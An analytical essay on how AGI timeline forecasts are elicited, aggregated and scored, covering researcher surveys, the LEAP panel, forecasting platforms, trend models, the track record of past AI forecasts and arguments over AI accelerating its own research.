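Forecasts of ordinary task performance are already far more precise. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted a model's score after fine-tuning from a description of the dataset and a short trial run. In 370 runs set aside for testing, 95.1% of the predictions were within three percentage points of the actual score. All the runs used the same model, and the forecasters knew what they were measuring.

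A reliable theory of behaviour would need comparable accuracy under harder conditions. Before training starts, it would have to predict which behaviours will change, for a dataset and a model that weren't used to build the theory. It would also have to predict how often each behaviour will occur, with a margin of error, for instance that 15% to 25% of answers to a certain kind of question will be hostile. Researchers would need to publish these forecasts before training and count how often the results fall outside the margin, including cases where the theory predicted no change but the model changed anyway. None of the methods tried so far meets this standard.

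## How AGI forecasts are elicited and why the answers differ

People who forecast AGI have no tested theory either. Some extrapolate trends in computing power or test results, but most of the well-known dates come from asking people. Organisations run one-off surveys of AI researchers, question standing panels every month, or invite anyone to post a forecast on a website. The dates differ by decades, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because organisations ask different questions and combine the answers in different ways.

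### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The organisers tried to reach everyone who published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered each participant $50. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, states in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 15% of those people responded.

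Different researchers answered different questions, which were assigned at random. Of these researchers, 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

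Each question also came in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for occupations).

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found a large difference between the two question formats in the raw answers about tasks. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, so those asked for the chance in 20 years should have given a median of about 50%, but their median was 30%. In Grace and colleagues' analysis, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities format presupposes that the chance will eventually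 reach 90%, while the fixed-years format lets people give a low number for every date.

### From three answers to a combined curve

Suppose a researcher answers 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, which were the median answers about tasks. To fill in the other years, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. Its height at t years from now is proportional to

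t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. They chose k and θ to minimise the squared differences between the researcher's probabilities and the curve's. For this researcher, a k of 1.5 and a θ of 17 years work well, giving about 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. The curve also supplies answers the researcher never gave, such as a 24% chance within ten years.

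A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that some of the curves fit badly. For example, one researcher gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that researcher's answers put it at 99.98%. But when he used more flexible curves that matched all three points, the combined result barely changed.

How to combine the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year. If three researchers give 5%, 10% and 90% for 2040, the average curve is at 35% that year, though the middle researcher gave 10%. The headline date, usually called the median, is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, and it may differ from the middle researcher's own date.

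Averaging the years instead wouldn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. For full automation of labor, the mean answer for the 50% date was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% can reduce the geometric mean to zero, and many researchers gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski settled on the median probability for each year, with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

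The table shows the years in which the average curves reached 50% in this survey and two earlier ones.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, since researchers from those two venues gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

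The 2023 forecasts seem to be the latest published from this survey series. In an *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace (2025) wrote that she had run another wave in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared on AI Impacts' blog by May 2026.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is strange because the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labor therefore can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers' answers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result, but random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same beliefs.

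Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. Only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, which rules out some reasons for a late date. The occupations question came after researchers had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Naming that occupation probably led them to give later dates, because it made them picture a hard case, while "every task" brings nothing so specific to mind. The questions differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the data which difference mattered.

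The shape of the curves makes the gap look larger, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in probability moves the date a long way. When Adamczewski repeated the original method, the tasks curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while the occupations curve reached the same probabilities in 2051, 2110 and 2843. The curves are therefore 20 years apart at 20% and more than 700 years apart at 80%. But the gap is also large in probabilities. In the fixed-years format, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years, and full automation of labor a 10% chance within 50.

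Researchers in the same survey also gave a date indirectly, by estimating how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 from the occupations question. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection covers one area of AI and assumes a constant pace, whereas 60% of researchers said progress had sped up.

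The effect of wording is therefore about five times as large as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that made news. Adamczewski mentions the sceptical reading that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable", so there may be no settled belief for a survey to measure. He still prefers to pool the two questions with equal weight, because a single number would be harder to quote selectively. Six of the seven papers he found that cited the 2023 survey and gave a date reported only the tasks result, and the other reported both. Together with his other changes, pooling gives a 50% date of 2073. But it would also hide the contradiction between the two answers, which may be the survey's most informative finding.

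Later accounts of a forecast sometimes change its definitions, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the 2047 milestone correctly in its summary. Later it describes the milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar taken from an older survey.

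### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, called LEAP. Its first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. They also included 60 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of participation and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' survey.

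For most numerical questions, each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, and the institute usually reports the median of the 50th percentiles. "The median forecast" therefore means something different here than in AI Impacts' survey, where it is the point at which an average curve crosses 50%.

The AGI question ran in April and May 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave the results in June. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level. (A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance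 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The question resolves once more than half of LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists. Panelists first gave the probability that this would happen before 2100, and then the year in which they expected it, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

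An expert with these forecasts gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts their unconditional 50% date somewhere in the late 2050s. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition. This calculation is rough because it treats median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all.

Voting lets the institute settle a question that has no agreed test, but panelists then have to forecast opinion as well as technology. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so a majority of the panel might agree that it has years after a system met the definition, or before one did. The institute committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050. For the same reason, accuracy prizes can do little to improve forecasts of such distant dates.

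LEAP's 2050 date and the 2047 date from AI Impacts' survey are for different milestones, so one does not confirm the other. LEAP's milestone is easier in several ways, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and allows the machine to cost more than a person. LEAP's experts gave a later date for what seems to be an easier target, even though they answered two and a half years after AI Impacts' respondents and AI had progressed a great deal in between.

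In both cases the date was 24 years away at the time of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe a suspected "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. They note that the evidence comes from a small dataset, and AI Impacts' earlier surveys don't fit the pattern, since their dates for high-level machine intelligence were 45 and 38 years away.

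### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first round, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

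Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but also sure that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel recognises it, and otherwise expect no one to call it rapid. This expert would also answer 23%, because that is the average share they expect.

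The institute accepted the point. A comment under its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), quotes the corrected report, which says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The later AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a specific event, a majority vote.

Critics also objected that panelists had to divide 100% among the three scenarios, with no option for progress slower than the slow one. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario contained contested predictions, such as a capable household robot. Defenders of the panel replied that most of what the scenario described was close to what AI could already do in 2025. The critics have a reasonable case against the original report's summary of the slow scenario as progress levelling off near current abilities. Panelists who expected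 progress to level off there, but did not expect household robots, had no accurate option.

Bouchard also points to a far larger wording effect in a 2023 survey by the same institute. People asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question was phrased as odds of "1 in X" and included examples of unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues say that the respondents were college graduates from the general public, and that AI researchers may be less easily swayed by wording because they are used to working with numbers.

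### Forecasting platforms and trend models

Respondents on forecasting platforms are self-selected. On Metaculus, for example, users answer the questions that interest them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They say platforms can react to news faster than annual surveys and have a good record on well-specified short-term questions.

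The 2033 date is much earlier than LEAP's. Sarma and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a platform has to turn "AGI" into criteria someone can check, which makes the definition narrower and easier to meet. This can't be the whole explanation, since Metaculus requires robotic skills and LEAP does not. The two also attract different forecasters.

In markets where people bet real money, the price of a contract that pays out decades from now is also a poor guide to the probability. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in 2050 is worth only about 31 cents today, even to someone certain of winning.

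Trend models calculate a date for AGI from a few people's guesses about the factors that determine it, instead of collecting many people's guesses about the date. The most influential was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020. It used estimates of the brain's computing capacity to estimate how much computing power a human-level system might need, then projected when that much would be available. Its median forecast was around 2050. Other analysts later updated models of this type to reflect faster recent progress and got dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the result by decades.

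Extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, is simpler:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A model with a one-hour horizon is 5.3 doublings away from a 40-hour week of work. That takes 37 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025, and 21 months if it doubles every four. At the same two rates, reaching a 2,000-hour working year takes 77 and 44 months. The choice of target affects the forecast about as much as the doubling time does, and the trend doesn't determine which target amounts to AGI.

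Modellers therefore still rely on judgement. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, separates its models' outputs from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include its forecasters' own adjustments. These forecasts can change quickly. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

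### Who chooses to answer

AI Impacts' survey had a 15% response rate, so it could easily have attracted people with strong views. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started finished, so few left when they saw the questions. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts determined the result, but it also means most forecasts came from people who had given the subject limited thought.

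Some bias remains, and at least one known source of it would make the headline date too late. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than other respondents did.

LEAP's sample was less balanced. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Employees of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and their main conclusions stayed the same. Weighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as how interested each person already was in AGI.

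People who volunteer for forecasting exercises tend to give earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Their short-term record doesn't show whether they are right, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who gave dates of 2030 or earlier did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who gave later dates.

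### Disagreement between groups, between people and within one person

| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | The site's AGI criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
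| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, by panel vote | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, by panel vote | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The differences between these rows get the most attention, but they are the hardest to interpret because the group, the date and the question often change together. Comparisons are clearest when either the group or the question stays roughly constant. When LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, their medians were three years apart. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers in LEAP's first three rounds. When similar researchers answered differently worded questions in 2023, the dates were 69 years apart. Wording can evidently matter more than profession, although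 this doesn't explain why self-selected forecasters give such early dates.

People within a group also disagree, which the group's median doesn't show. After pooling the tasks and occupations questions, Adamczewski found that a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. Some of that range comes from the wording, since the researchers had answered different questions, but panelists who answer the same question can also disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

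Each forecaster is also uncertain. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the typical LEAP expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving before 2039 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065. In AI Impacts' survey, the median answers for the 10% and 90% points were 5 and 50 years, so a researcher who gave both answers would have an 80% range from 2028 to 2073.

Murphy and colleagues measure how much of the total spread comes from each person's uncertainty and how much from disagreement between people. They use a standard identity:

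total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' centres

Suppose one forecaster's dates centre on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The centres are each ten years from their mean of 2045, so the variance between forecasters is also 100, and each source contributes half of the total. LEAP found a very similar split. Averaged over all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them. Learning which expert to believe would therefore remove only about half of the variance.

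The confidence band around the average curve in AI Impacts' survey shows how precisely the organisers know the researchers' average opinion, not how much the researchers disagree. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, even though opinions had not converged.

A median alone leaves out most of this information. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 but 10% in 2027, and the earlier date matters more to anyone deciding what to prepare for this decade. The middle of the distribution also sometimes represents very few researchers. Adamczewski found that their estimates for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He recommends giving at least two points on the curve, and his own summary is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

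## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

A summary of what researchers expect is useful only if their expectations help predict what will happen. Nobody can check this yet for AGI dates, but forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about AI, and some of these can now be checked. In most of those cases, AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

### Scoring a probability

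The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models that year. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. Epoch AI reports that all three ratings went up. The squared errors of these forecasts are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

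Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. For example, someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.09 by reporting 10%, 0.10 by reporting 0% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

AGI forecasts are hard to score because most of the predicted dates are still ahead, and each year without AGI does little to show which forecasters are better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debated threats to humanity for four months. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to Hadshar's write-up with the institute, superforecasters gave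 this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%. Their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0081 if Bostrom doesn't affirm it, both nearly perfect, and 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, both terrible. Because AGI can arrive only once, even its arrival would provide just one outcome for judging all the forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three are about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth is about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

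| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

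The same people expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so they weren't sceptical about all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, so the experts' lead on AI comes from just four closely related questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

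### Todd's review of the past 18 months

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

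Todd is on the LEAP panel, and the results on several of its questions support him. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast a lower score, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again higher than most, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panelists expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

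These misses aren't independent, since one burst of progress in AI could produce all of them. Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also misjudged how test scores grow. If scores double at a steady rate, the time it takes to rise from 2% to 4% is enough to rise from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

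The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, now published, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. Murphy and colleagues' experts answered a LEAP question about solving such a problem by 2040. If the September result holds up, the quarter who gave more than 81% will score below 0.04, and the quarter who gave less than 30% will score above 0.49. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

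### How well the ranking holds up

The tournament supports Todd's view that superforecasters were slower than experts to expect AI progress. LEAP supports it less strongly, because *Introducing LEAP* reports few differences between the two groups, although experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. As Todd's ranking implies, experts expected much faster progress than the public and much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies. But the 2054 date came from AI researchers, so the experts' advantage doesn't extend to every subject.

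The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey, most of whom had short timelines, forecast some results accurately but were too high or too low on others. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly as accurate on a test of machine learning research. Their forecast was too low for cybersecurity tasks (62%, when AI reached 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems (88%, when AI reached 80.9%). They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

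By contrast, the forecasters underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for three leading AI companies was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic about revenue. People often assume that forecasters instead exaggerate how useful AI will be.

Todd's kind verdict on company leaders needs the most qualification. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September 2026, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. Four had failed:

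- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, five predictions are a tiny sample, and Hinton is a researcher, not a company head. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, which is compatible with Todd's rule. Musk's prediction is harder to excuse as a slight miss, because eleven months after his deadline even the AI Futures Project gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

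Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can also be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition than Anthropic had given.

### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made many specific predictions, which its writers later graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company at that point.

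Lifland and Kokotajlo got the headline figure of 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects test scores and data-centre construction. The figure was only 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this is mainly because they now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had believed, so the scenario's starting estimate was too high. That explanation is reasonable, but it means they misjudged what AI was already doing as well as how fast it would progress.

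### One group's changing dates

In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* published both men's past median forecasts for AGI. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some early forecasts used looser definitions. The April 2026 dates below include the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported that month.

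| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers made the delay in January look larger than it was by comparing the new medians with 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast.

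The group moved its dates later partly because events had gone more slowly than in the scenario, and partly because it had corrected errors in its forecasting model and then built a new one. In April it moved them earlier because new models were completing longer coding tasks than it had expected. Kokotajlo also revised his estimate of how long the tasks AI can complete, at 80% reliability, would need to be before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. He cut it from three years to one because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

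In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, in November, they forecast much earlier dates, after a report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They inferred from the report that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

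### Learning from evidence, or not knowing?

It can be reasonable to change a forecast and later change it back, but there is a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to move. If someone starts by giving an event a probability p, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), which measures the initial uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI before 2028 went from 45% to 20% and then to 50%. The squared changes are 0.0625 and 0.09, or about 0.15 in total. The limit is about 0.25, so a swing of that size is compatible with responding sensibly to news.

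A long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who can see which way the next change will go should make it now. Lifland's median moved earlier at every update from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years altogether. Time passing without AGI should, by itself, have pushed it later. He says that in 2021 he was allowing for the fact that people who work on AI tend to be those who expect it soon. In 2022 he admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. He seems to have learned from the evidence too slowly.

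The model's sensitivity to one setting is a further reason for doubt. The setting controls whether each doubling of the length of coding tasks gets easier or harder to achieve. In a discussion with the blogger titotal, who had criticised the group's earlier work, a commenter changed the setting in the December 2025 version so that the difficulty stayed constant. AI that could replace a company's software engineers then didn't arrive until 2042 in the model. A few months of data can't determine that setting well, so forecasters have to decide largely by judgement how much each new result should count.

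It also adds little evidence when many people change their minds together. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines became popular in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how opinion had swung back by the end of the year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects a similar set of forecasts that moved earlier in November 2026, along with the views of many sceptics. These forecasters were responding to the same report that had moved Lifland and colleagues, so their changes are several readings of one piece of evidence.

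### From one-year questions to AGI

Even an excellent record on one-year questions may be little evidence of skill at predicting AGI dates. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, accuracy also had almost no correlation with the AGI dates people gave. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

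People can agree about next year's AI test scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over whether high scores show that AGI is near, so a correct forecast of the scores wouldn't favour either.

Long-range models have the same problem. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's biological anchors model moved its median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that even 2043 now feels late. But that impression depends on how close today's AI seems to AGI, and the forecasters disagree about that.

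The record of short-range forecasts still counts against some of the reasons for expecting AGI late. The prediction that AI would take decades to solve major problems in mathematics was wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether high test scores translate into useful work. AI revenue has grown much faster than forecast, but Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

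## The cases for AGI within a few years and for a longer wait

Most forecasters now accept that AI has improved faster than they expected. Those who expect AGI within a few years think AI will soon take over AI research and speed it up enormously. Those who expect a longer wait think research and the wider economy depend on things that better software can't quickly supply. Both positions rely on a view about how well AI generalises from tasks whose results a machine can check to tasks whose results it can't.

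### How AI research could speed itself up

AI researchers write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If AI does more of this work, better AI arrives sooner and can then do still more of it. People call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion.

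Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI speeds up AI research, because researchers also use up the easy improvements. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the rate at which AI does research, but that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

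Besides full automation, an explosion therefore requires that improvements not get harder to find too quickly and that extra research labour produce roughly proportional progress.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

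The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

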